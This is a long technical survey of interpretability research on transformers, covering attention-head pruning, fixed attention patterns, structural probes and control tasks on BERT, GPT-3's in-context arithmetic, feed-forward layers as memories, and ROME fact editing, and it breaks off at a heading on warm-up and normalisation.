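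They compared these trees with the output of an ordinary parser. For German sentences being translated into French, the trees scored 43.6%, compared with 34.8% for the best simple rule and 29.3% for a transformer with random, untrained weights. The untrained network's low score shows that the structure came from training. Across the three languages, the trees beat the best simple rule by 6 to 13 points. This is clearer evidence of grammar than Raganato and Tiedemann had found, but the trees were still poor. One tree had "their plants" and "have been damaged" on opposite sides, although the first is the subject of the second.

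Even a perfect syntax tree would not have shown that the model used grammar to translate. Researchers still had to find out which heads the translation depended on and test the model with heads removed.

### Finding the heads that matter

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, trained base-size models to translate English into Russian, German and French, each on 2.5 million sentence pairs from WMT, a standard collection. They trained another Russian model on 6 million pairs of subtitles. To rank the encoder heads, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score of the model's preferred next word and works backwards, dividing the score among the units that produced it. If a unit v is a weighted sum of units u, the share that goes back to one of them is

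share of u = W_uv u / Σ W_u′v u′

where W_uv is the weight between u and v, and the sum runs over all the units that feed into v. If a value of 3 is the sum of a 2 and a 1, two thirds of the credit goes to the first and one third to the second. Voita and colleagues repeated this down to the encoder heads and averaged the results over many sentences. The method ignores the neurons' cut-offs at zero, so it is an approximation.

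In each layer, a few heads got much more credit than the rest. Most of these heads put nearly all their attention on a single word. Voita and colleagues then looked for roles that heads played, and used numerical tests for most of those roles. The 2017 appendix had instead relied on words like "apparently".

They called a head positional if its strongest weight fell on the same neighbour, either the previous word or the next one, at least 90% of the time. Many of the top-ranked heads passed this test. They called a head syntactic if it picked out a grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than a rule that always chose the most common distance for that relation. A parser supplied the correct answers. These are the percentages for the best heads in the English-to-Russian model trained on WMT data:

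| Attention from | Best head | Fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Verb to its subject | 45 | 35 |
| Subject to its verb | 52 | 35 |
| Verb to its object | 78 | 41 |
| Object to its verb | 73 | 41 |
| Noun to its adjective | 74 | 72 |
| Adjective to its noun | 82 | 72 |
| Verb to its adverb | 48 | 46 |
| Adverb to its verb | 52 | 46 |

The result for objects is strong because a head that attends at a fixed distance could not produce it. The result for adjectives is weak in one direction because an English adjective usually comes right before its noun, so a head can find the adjective by position. The best head for subjects missed them more than half the time in this model, while the best one in the subtitle model found 77%. Voita and colleagues thought this might be because about half the subjects in subtitles are "I", "we" or "you", compared with 9% in the WMT data, which would make it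 more useful for the model to track them. They left this question for later work.

The third role was unexpected: in the first layer of every model, the top-ranked head attended to the rarest words in the sentence. Excluding sentences made up entirely of very common words, this head in the subtitle model attended most to the rarest word 66% of the time, and to one of the two rarest 83% of the time. The 2017 drawings gave no sign of such a head, and it isn't obvious why a translation system would need one.

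### Removing heads

Voita and colleagues then made the model give up as many heads as it could. They multiplied the output of each encoder head by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and carried on training with a penalty for open gates:

L = L_translation + λ Σ (1 − P(gate i is closed))

The first term is the ordinary translation error. The second counts the heads likely to stay open, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Training works by small adjustments and can't switch a gate directly between open and closed, so the researchers drew each gate's value at random from a distribution and let training adjust the distribution. By the end, nearly every gate was either fully open or fully closed. They froze the decoder's weights so that it could not compensate for the missing heads.

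Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from the English-to-Russian model lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU. The subtitle model lost 0.25 BLEU with just four heads left. Heads with a recognisable role were removed last, and a subtitle model with 17 heads left still had heads performing every role.

The decoder was frozen while the gates closed, but the encoder's remaining weights kept training, and Voita and colleagues saw some positional heads begin to track grammatical relations as well. The experiment therefore shows that an encoder can work with ten heads, but not that the other 38 had been doing nothing.

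In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) took an existing English-to-French model of the larger 2017 size, with 16 heads per attention block, and set the output of one head at a time to zero without retraining. Only 8 of the 96 encoder heads made a statistically significant difference when removed, and for half of those the translations got better. The most damaging removal lowered the BLEU score by 0.53, from 36.05.

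Removing heads one at a time can make them look less important than they are. If two heads carry the same information, the model can lose either one without harm, but perhaps not both. So Michel and colleagues also removed multiple heads together, drawing from all three kinds and starting with those they estimated to matter least. They could remove about 20% of the heads with no noticeable loss, but the score fell sharply when they removed more.

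When they cut only encoder heads and kept a fifth of them, the score fell by about 6 points, to around 30 BLEU. Voita and colleagues also kept about a fifth and lost 0.15 points. The two groups used different models, test sets and ways of choosing heads, but much of the difference is probably because only Voita's group retrained its model. Many of the removed heads must have been doing something useful that the rest of the network could learn to do.

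Both groups found that cross-attention was the hardest to remove. Michel and colleagues could keep only the best head in most blocks with little loss in translation quality, but doing this in the last cross-attention block lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU. When Voita and colleagues put gates on all 144 heads, the gates on encoder heads closed first. In the decoder, the heads that attended to the translation so far survived mostly in the lower layers, and cross-attention heads survived mostly in the upper ones. They took this to mean that the lower layers mainly model the target language, while the upper layers bring in the source sentence.

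### Replacing learned attention with fixed patterns

Many heads just attend to a neighbouring word, so they may not need to be trained. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, built models in which only one of the eight heads in each encoder layer learned where to attend. The other seven followed rules written by hand. One attended to the current word, one to the previous word and one to the next. The remaining four covered the words further to the left, the words further to the right, the start of the sentence and the end.

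With 2.9 million training pairs, the English-to-German model with fixed attention patterns scored 24.63 BLEU, compared with 25.02 for an ordinary transformer. From German to English, the scores were 30.61 and 30.99. Neither difference was statistically significant. With little training data, the fixed patterns did better, by as much as 3 BLEU from Vietnamese to English, where there were only 133,000 training pairs. Raganato and colleagues had expected this, because a small dataset may not be enough to learn even simple patterns.

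The researchers also switched heads off after training. The German-to-English model lost 3.26 BLEU without its previous-word heads and 0.78 without its learned ones. But a model trained with all eight encoder heads fixed from the start scored 30.56, almost the same as the version with a learned head, so a trained model can depend on a head that it could have been trained without.

You, Sun and Iyyer (2020), in *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, fixed the heads in the decoder too. Each head took a weighted average around the previous, current or next word. The word at the centre got a weight of 0.40, the words on either side 0.24 each and the next ones out about 0.05, whatever the sentence said. In a second version they fixed the cross-attention as well, using the average ratio of sentence lengths to guess which source word to centre on. In a third, they put back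 a single learned cross-attention head in the last layer. Some of their BLEU scores were:

| Translation task | All attention learned | Encoder and decoder heads fixed | Cross-attention fixed too | One learned cross-attention head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German (WMT) | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| English to French (WMT) | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |
| English to Romanian | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
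| English to Japanese | 20.9 | 20.7 | 10.6 | 18.5 |

Fixing the encoder and decoder heads lowered BLEU by at most 1.2 points on any of the eight tasks, and raised it slightly on two. Fixing all the heads lowered it by about 5 to 10 points. The larger drop makes sense because the word a translator needs next depends on the sentence, and a rule based on average lengths will often point to the wrong one.

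Translation does depend on some information from neighbouring words. When You and colleagues removed the encoder and decoder heads altogether, the English-to-Romanian BLEU score fell from 33.0 to 27.0. They suspected that the feed-forward layers made up for the missing flexibility in the models with fixed attention, so they tested four-layer versions of the fixed and ordinary models without feed-forward layers. As they had predicted, the fixed model lost more (3.2 BLEU, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary one).

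BLEU is an average over whole texts, so it can hide particular kinds of damage. Dropping a "not", for example, may barely lower the score even though it reverses the meaning. Weiqiu You and colleagues therefore used pairs of German translations, one correct and one with a deliberate mistake, and checked which the model rated as more probable. On agreement between subject and verb, the ordinary model was right 87.5% of the time, the model with fixed encoder and decoder heads 85.8%, and the fully fixed model 82.5%. The gap grew as the subject and verb moved further apart. When the mistake was to leave out *nicht* ("not"), the three models were right 94.0%, 91.4% and 83.2% of the time, respectively.

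Raganato and colleagues found a similar weakness in translating words with several meanings, such as the German *Schlange*, which can be a snake or a queue. With a full six-layer decoder, the model with seven fixed heads chose the right meaning as often as the ordinary model. With a one-layer decoder it did slightly worse, at 79.3% compared with 80.4% on one test, and switching off the learned head lowered its score to 76.1%. The learned head had apparently been providing information from the rest of the sentence that helped identify the right meaning.

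### Whether attention explains an output

While these groups were removing heads, others were arguing about whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the common assumption that the words with the most attention are the ones responsible for the output. They mainly used LSTMs that read a text in both directions, followed by one layer of attention. The tasks were classifying texts, answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the study did not test transformers or translation.

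First, Jain and Wallace measured how much each word mattered in two other ways, by calculating how sensitive the output was to the word and by checking how much the output changed when the word was deleted. If attention showed importance, these rankings should have matched the ranking by attention. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the average for film reviews was 0.37 for sensitivity and about 0.30 for deletion, and no dataset averaged above 0.5. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before averaging, attention matched sensitivity much better, at about 0.65 for film reviews. Jain and Wallace attributed the weaker match to the recurrent layers, which, like the layers of a transformer, mix information from the whole text into the vector at each position.

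Then they changed the attention weights of a trained model and held everything else fixed. One review, which the model rated as almost certainly negative, contained the words "what a waste of time", and the attention was mostly on "waste". They found another set of weights that put the attention on "was" and gave the same rating. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the rating by only 0.006. But when a hospital record did show diabetes, usually because of a few telling words, moving the attention away from those words changed the answer.

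Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's results on ranking but not the conclusion they drew from altered attention weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights by shuffling them randomly or by running a computer search separately on each text, and had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that alternative weights are easy to find when the output is a single number and the text has 179 words, the average for the film reviews. They used the same kind of LSTM as Jain and Wallace, but only the tasks with two possible answers.

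They began by giving every word equal attention. This made almost no difference to accuracy on two sets of news articles, so the models hadn't needed attention there. Tampering with it couldn't prove anything for those datasets, so they dropped them. They also retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies without any tampering. It hardly varied for short film-review sentences but varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the tampered weights for that group less striking.

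Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained complete models to give the same answers as the original model while attending to different words. They succeeded on all four remaining datasets, although the attention could not move as far as in Jain and Wallace's version. This showed that a model can give the same answers with a different pattern of attention. But the original patterns were more useful when Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processed each word separately and set how much weight it gave each one. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from the model trained to differ. The alternative weights did as well as the original ones only on the anaemia records.

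These results are compatible. Jain and Wallace showed that one cannot determine from attention alone why a model gave an answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed this with a fairer test, and also showed that attention contains real information about which words matter. They said that whether this counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible account or one that is faithful to what the model did.

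It is unclear how much of this applies to translation. A translation model chooses among tens of thousands of words at every step, so it should be harder to redirect its attention without changing the output. Translation quality fell substantially when You and colleagues set the cross-attention to a fixed pattern, which also suggests this, although they trained new models rather than altering existing ones.

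In translation, people had mostly hoped that cross-attention would show which source word each translated word came from. *Neural Machine Translation* collects several findings that it often doesn't. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, confirmed this for transformers and found a reason. Much of the attention goes to source tokens that carry little information, and the model uses them to regulate how much each prediction depends on the source sentence and how much on the translation so far. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so even a head with nothing useful to copy has to attend to some tokens. Ferrando and Costa-jussà concluded that cross-attention is a good guide to the model's predictions, even though it is a poor guide to word alignment.

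### What the 2017 appendix got right and wrong

Based on a few drawings, Vaswani and colleagues had written that heads "clearly" learn different tasks. Later tests support this claim. Heads differ, most behave consistently from sentence to sentence, and a few find objects and subjects much better than any rule based on distance.

The drawings gave a misleading idea of what heads typically do, though. They showed heads that seemed to follow phrases, pronouns and sentence structure, whereas many of the heads that matter most in the encoder copy from the next or previous word. All the drawings also came from the encoder, where later researchers could remove most of the attention or replace it with fixed patterns with little loss in translation quality. None showed cross-attention, whose removal harmed translation most. The experiments on removing or fixing heads didn't test the two heads that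 Vaswani and colleagues thought identified what "its" refers to.

The 2017 explanation for using several heads, that a single head has to average different kinds of information together, now looks incomplete. Michel and colleagues could cut most blocks of a trained model to one head, so at least some of the benefit of having several may come during training. In their experiments on a smaller German-to-English model, all heads mattered about equally in the first two passes through the data, and a group of dispensable ones appeared only later. Voita and colleagues cut a model from 144 heads to 26 and got 28.90 BLEU, but a new model trained with heads in only those 26 positions reached 28.41. They suggested that heads are less likely to learn important roles when there are few of them from the start, but neither group tested this directly.

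For a translation model of the 2017 kind, researchers can now name the roles of many encoder heads and measure the effect of removing them. They know much less about the decoder, mainly which layers rely most on the source sentence. The feed-forward layers hold the largest share of the base model's weights, but researchers only removed whole layers in these experiments and did not study what individual neurons respond to. They also did not trace any single translated word step by step from the source sentence to the output.

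Researchers have since developed finer methods, but they have applied them mainly to language models with only a writing stack. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), for example, examines how Gemma, Qwen and Llama models select an output language. It copies internal states from one run of a model to another and scores the resulting translations. It also uses sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's internal state as a few active features out of many thousands. It is unclear whether anyone has applied these methods to a model with two stacks, like the 2017 transformers.

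## 2018 to 2023: What larger models store, and abilities their developers did not plan

In 2018 OpenAI and Google each took half of the translation model and trained it on ordinary text, without translations or labels. OpenAI's GPT models kept the decoder, which generates text, and learned to predict the next token. Google's BERT kept the encoder, where each position can draw on the words on both sides of it. BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words of English to fill in masked words and to judge whether two sentences were adjacent in the original text.

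To use BERT for a particular job, such as answering questions, people added a small output layer and trained the model a little further on labelled examples. This step, called fine-tuning, produced record scores on many tests, but it was unclear why it worked so well. The 2017 team had trained a model to translate and measured how well it translated, whereas BERT's developers trained a model to fill in blanks and did not know what it had learned that made it so useful for other tasks. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) says the mechanisms behind its performance "still remain unclear". Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) reviewed more than 150 studies of the model in *A Primer in BERTology* and reached much the same view. They added that the size of such models limits how often researchers can retrain them with parts removed, which is how the 2017 team had learned which parts mattered.

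### Learning from examples in the prompt

OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, about 2,700 times as many as the base translation model. If a prompt contains a few solved examples of a task followed by an unsolved one, GPT-3 may solve it, although its weights don't change. Its predecessor, GPT-2, did this badly, scoring 4% on one set of factual questions. Brown, Mann and colleagues (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020) guessed that the ability would grow with size, and trained GPT-3 to find out. They hoped for the general ability but didn't program it, and they had to test the model to learn which tasks it could do.

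One of these tasks was arithmetic, with 2,000 random problems of each kind. Given solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions. With four digits it was right about a quarter of the time, and with five about a tenth. The next largest model they trained, with 13 billion weights, got two-digit additions and subtractions right only half the time and scored less than 10% on the other arithmetic problems. Someone who had tested only that model would have had little reason to expect GPT-3's scores.

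GPT-3 might have memorised the answers, so the researchers searched its training data for the three-digit problems. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The model's mistakes, such as not carrying a 1, also looked like failed calculations. But *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, cites evidence that models do arithmetic much better on numbers that are common in text. GPT-3 could add 12345678 and 87654321, for example, but was poor at large numbers in general. It had apparently learned something between a table of answers and the method taught in school, but researchers can't tell from the scores what it was.

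Examples in the prompt clearly helped on another task, removing stray punctuation from inside a word. GPT-3 succeeded 8% of the time with only an instruction, 45% with one example and about 67% with a hundred. It could hardly ever spell a reversed word forwards, however many examples it had.

Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned such tasks from the prompt or recognised them from training. They thought the answer varied by task, because a model must have learned to translate during training but is less likely to have seen words full of stray punctuation. They called understanding how this learning works "an important unexplored direction". Other researchers have since proposed part of a mechanism, in which attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

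### Looking for grammar trees in BERT's vectors

Researchers mostly used probes to study what BERT had learned. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced one to test whether BERT's vectors contain the whole grammatical tree of a sentence. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a less technical account of the work, uses the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the words "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who had run out. In the dependency tree, "chef" is one link away from "was", while "store" is four links away, even though it comes right before "was" in the sentence.

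Anyone who knows the number of links between every pair of words can redraw the tree by joining the pairs that are one link apart. Hewitt and Manning therefore looked for these numbers in the distances between BERT's vectors. The vectors also hold a great deal besides grammar, so the probe first multiplies them by a matrix B that picks out the relevant part:

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are BERT's vectors for two words, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Training leaves BERT's weights fixed and adjusts only B, so that d(i, j) comes as close as possible to the number of links between the two words in linguists' analyses of the sentences.

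The researchers squared the distance because it worked better in practice, and geometry may explain why. If each link in the tree is a step of length 1, at right angles to every other step, then by Pythagoras the squared distance between "store" and "was" is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, which equals the number of links, while the ordinary distance is 2.

For each new sentence, the researchers calculated the distances between all the words and drew the tree that connected them with the smallest total distance. With vectors from the 15th of the 24 layers in BERT-large, the larger of two versions, these trees had 82.5% of the correct links. Joining each word to the next one gave 48.9%. The best baseline, a recurrent layer with random weights, gave 59.8%, so most of BERT's lead over simple word order must come from its training. Restricting B to 64 or 128 of the 1,024 dimensions hardly lowered the score,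 so the tree takes up a small part of the space.

This is much stronger evidence of grammar than Raganato and Tiedemann found in the attention weights of translation models, where the best head barely beat a rule that joins neighbouring words. The comparison is a little unfair, because Hewitt and Manning's probe learned from correct trees and the earlier method didn't. Still, Rogers and colleagues concluded from several studies that attention weights do not directly encode a sentence's structure, but that researchers can recover it from the vectors.

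Squared distance may not be the best description of how BERT arranges this information. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020), an ordinary parser with as many trained weights as the probe found 11.1 percentage points more of the links in English, although the probe was better at predicting distances. Researchers have since extended the probe and applied it to large language models. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a version that recovers the direction and type of each link. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) scores each grammatical relation separately, because a good average could hide a relation that the probe usually misses.

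Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, gave probes access to more and more of BERT's layers and recorded when each kind of label became readable. On average, parts of speech came first, then phrases and grammatical links, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. Traditional language software ran these steps in roughly the same order. The order could differ for individual sentences. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the lower layers labelled Toronto as a place. After probes on higher layers identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked", the label changed to an organisation, here a sports team.

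### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe trains on labelled examples, so it may learn the task instead of reading the answer from the model. If a vector only identifies the word "dog", a large enough probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun, and would then score well even if the model had learned nothing about nouns.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

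They tested probes on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% of the real tags right, but also 92.8% of the random ones. A linear probe, which has no hidden layer, got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones. The probe with a hidden layer can memorise so well that its score on the real tags reveals little about ELMo. Belinkov and colleagues had used probes with a hidden layer on their translation models in 2017.

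The control also complicates comparisons between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy on parts of speech than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer may score well partly because it is easier to identify the word from that layer's vectors. The same effect could contribute to other findings that place word structure in a network's lower layers, including those for translation models.

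Random tags are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a real word can change category, as "love" does between noun and verb, but the control task always gives a word the same tag. The best way to solve the task is therefore pure memorisation, and the task resembles nothing in language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but a different test had indicated the opposite. This may be because the model's own abilities help with the random task, which Hewitt and Liang's method assumes they cannot.

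Researchers still use control tasks, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for judging probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to probes that predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will let the model recover the right answer when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To check for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

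### What researchers knew about BERT by 2020

Even a well-controlled probe can show only that information is present. Tenney and colleagues warned that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used." The review by Rogers and colleagues describes several cases where BERT seemed not to use information it had. Probes found parts of speech, sentence structure and the roles of people and things in its vectors, but in one study its predictions did not change when the researcher shuffled a sentence's words or removed its subject and object. Rogers and colleagues thought it more likely that BERT could do its tasks without much grammar than that its grammar was incomplete.

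A different kind of experiment gave some evidence that BERT uses grammatical information. When researchers removed information about parts of speech from BERT's vectors, it became worse at predicting words. Like removing attention heads, this tests what the model depends on.

BERT's knowledge of the world was just as mixed. It could complete some factual sentences about as well as systems that looked the answers up in a database. It could fill in that people walk into houses and that houses are big, but not that houses are bigger than people. Some of its apparent knowledge came from stereotypes; for example, it predicted that anyone with an Italian-sounding name was Italian. When researchers swapped the names in a test of which expressions refer to the same person, 85% of BERT's predictions changed. These weaknesses were found in one model from 2018 and don't set a limit on what transformers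 can do.

Rogers and colleagues also reported that different methods could give contradictory results. BERT ranked above RoBERTa, a closely related model, with one method of extracting trees and below it with another. They concluded that most studies were wrong to rely on a single test.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

Much of this research looked at attention, although the feed-forward layers in a typical language model have twice as many weights as the attention layers. Each transformer layer has about 4d² attention weights and 8d² feed-forward weights, where d is the length of the vectors. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) investigated what the feed-forward layers do.

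They proposed that each neuron works like an entry in a memory, with its incoming weights as a key that matches certain kinds of text and its outgoing weights as the value stored under that key. The formula looks much like the one for attention, except that training fixes these keys and values, whereas an attention head computes its own from each sentence. Vaswani and colleagues had already pointed out this resemblance, according to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022). But nobody had established whether the keys of a trained model matched anything a person could recognise.

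Geva and colleagues used a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. They picked ten neurons per layer at random, 160 in all. For each neuron, they recorded how strongly it fired after each word of every sentence in the training data, and kept the 25 sentence openings that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns in each list. A pattern had to occur in at least three of the 25 texts, which the researchers assumed would rarely happen by chance. The students described each pattern and marked it as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

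The researchers found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered between 65% and 80% of the texts. One neuron in the first layer responded to texts ending in "substitutes". One in the last layer responded to texts about television programmes, which had no particular wording in common. Shallow patterns dominated the first nine layers, and semantic ones became more common in the layers above. As a check, the researchers deleted words from the texts and measured how much the activation changed. Deleting the last word changed it most, but had less effect in the upper layers, as expected if those neurons respond to topics.

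The experiment has some weaknesses. Only one student examined each neuron, and was looking for patterns from the start. The average neuron had 3.6 patterns, so most did not stand for a single idea. The 25 texts were the ones that activated the neuron most strongly in a very large collection, and may not represent texts that activate it more weakly.

The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues used the matrix that produces the model's final scores to turn each neuron's value into a ranking of possible next words. They then checked whether the top word was the one that actually followed the text that activated the neuron most strongly. It almost never was in the first ten layers. In the upper layers, the words matched for about 3.5% of neurons, far above chance (0.0004%) but still a small minority. The lower layers may write in a form that this matrix cannot translate into words.

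Reading neurons one at a time also fails to explain most predictions. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, or roughly 400 to 2,000 of them. In at least 68% of cases, the word ranked highest by the layer as a whole was not ranked highest by any single neuron. Research in 2026 likewise found facts spread across many individually readable neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the entries a model already has are almost as readable as the features that researchers train a second network to extract.

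### Locating and editing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a model keeps a particular fact. They worked with the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights and completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. The first run is normal, and the researchers save every internal state. In the second they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so that the model usually gets the answer wrong. The third run has the same noise, but they restore one saved state and see how much of the right answer comes back:

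effect of a state = P("Seattle" with noise and that state restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. The researchers proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject, and that attention later carries those facts to the position where the model must answer.

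They tested this by trying to move the Space Needle to Paris. Their method, ROME, changes a single matrix W, the second one in a middle feed-forward layer. It treats W as a memory in which multiplying by a key k gives a value. The key for the Space Needle, k\*, is the average pattern of neuron activations at the end of its name, over 50 short random introductions. To get the new value, v\*, the researchers search for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris" while leaving its predictions after "Space Needle is a" nearly unchanged. They then replace W with

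W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*, as intended. The matrix C records which keys tend to occur in Wikipedia text, and including it changes other stored values as little as possible.

The researchers then tried 7,500 false facts. A good edit should still work when the prompt is reworded, and it should not change what the model says about similar subjects. For example, the model should still say that other buildings in Seattle are in Seattle. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the model preferred the answer named in the column heading.

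| GPT-2 XL | False answer, original wording | False answer, reworded | True answer, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, so the edit had evidently changed more than one sentence. The model still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy, as it had before. But the edit worked in only one direction, since the model stores "The Space Needle is in Seattle" separately from "The landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". Volunteers also found text from edited models slightly less fluent than text from models fine-tuned with a limit on how much their weights could change.

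Meng and colleagues took the success of these edits as confirmation that they had found where the model stored facts. On average, edits worked best in the layers that tracing had identified. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether this held for individual facts, using 652 that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside the layers that editing methods usually change. If editing works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact.

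The tracing results barely helped predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, edits were slightly less successful when tracing found a larger effect there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But they got similar results with stricter measures of success, with other editing methods, and when they tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. Across these tests, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained.

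Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, since all of them add to the same residual stream. They wrote, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any given fact. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can change the answer, but not that the answer was stored there. Hase and colleagues did not think this made causal tracing wrong. It measures where information about a fact is present as the model runs, which is a separate question from where best to intervene.

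They found that always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing a layer from the tracing results for each fact. The editing methods that followed ROME, including MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET, still build on causal tracing, according to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024). These methods can still succeed because tracing averaged over many facts also points to early-to-middle layers.

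## 2019 to 2026: Explaining after the fact why the design trains well

Since 2019 researchers have tried to explain why design choices that the 2017 team made largely by trial and error help transformers train so well. Probing a model or editing a fact in it can't explain this, because those methods only show what training has put into the weights. Researchers can now explain fairly well why attention scores need shrinking and why many heads attend to meaningless tokens. They have partial and competing explanations for the slow start to training and the placement of layer normalisation. For the types of neuron that have replaced those of 2017, they had only test results until 2026, when a theory appeared for much simpler networks.

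### Dividing attention scores by √d_k

Vaswani and colleagues justified dividing by √d_k with the assumption that queries and keys are independent random vectors. The assumption is roughly true when training starts, since the weights are random, but *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that it stops being true as queries start to match particular keys.

When the products of matching entries are random, positive and negative ones mostly cancel, and the typical size of their sum grows as √d_k. If the products are positive on average, the sum grows as d_k. Suppose the average product is 0.25. With 64 entries, the sum is about 16, and dividing by √64, or 8, gives a score of 2. With 1,024 entries, the sum is about 256, and dividing by √1,024, or 32, gives a score of 8. Longer keys still produce larger scores, which the division was meant to prevent. Dividing by d_k gives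 0.25 in both cases, so Yang and colleagues recommended that instead, with a tunable constant multiplier.

Researchers found that after one training step under the usual rules, attention scores changed more in wider models. In one case, transformers with vectors of 8,192 entries broke down partway through training. The researchers reproduced the breakdown in a model with only 256 entries, traced it to attention scores that had grown out of control, and then confirmed the same cause in the large model. This is much better evidence that large scores do harm than "Attention Is All You Need" had offered in 2017, which was only a suspicion.

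Dividing by d_k was one of several changes that Yang and colleagues made together. They adjusted the starting weights and learning rates to the width of the model, so that the best training settings for a small model would also suit a large one. On English-to-German translation, they tuned a model with 15 million weights and copied its settings to one with 211 million. The large model scored 26.34 BLEU (the median of three trials), compared with 26.40 for the default settings. When they copied settings without these changes, training failed. These results support the theory as a whole, but don't show how much dividing by d_k contributed.

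For many models, dividing by √d_k and dividing by d_k are equivalent. The larger of the two 2017 translation models had more heads, but both had keys of 64 entries, so √d_k was 8 in each. Dividing by 64 instead would have changed the scores only by a constant factor, which training could make up for. Yang and colleagues also couldn't explain why the best settings stop changing at a fairly small width while the model keeps improving as it gets wider, which they called a theoretical puzzle.

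### Warm-up and the placement of normalisation

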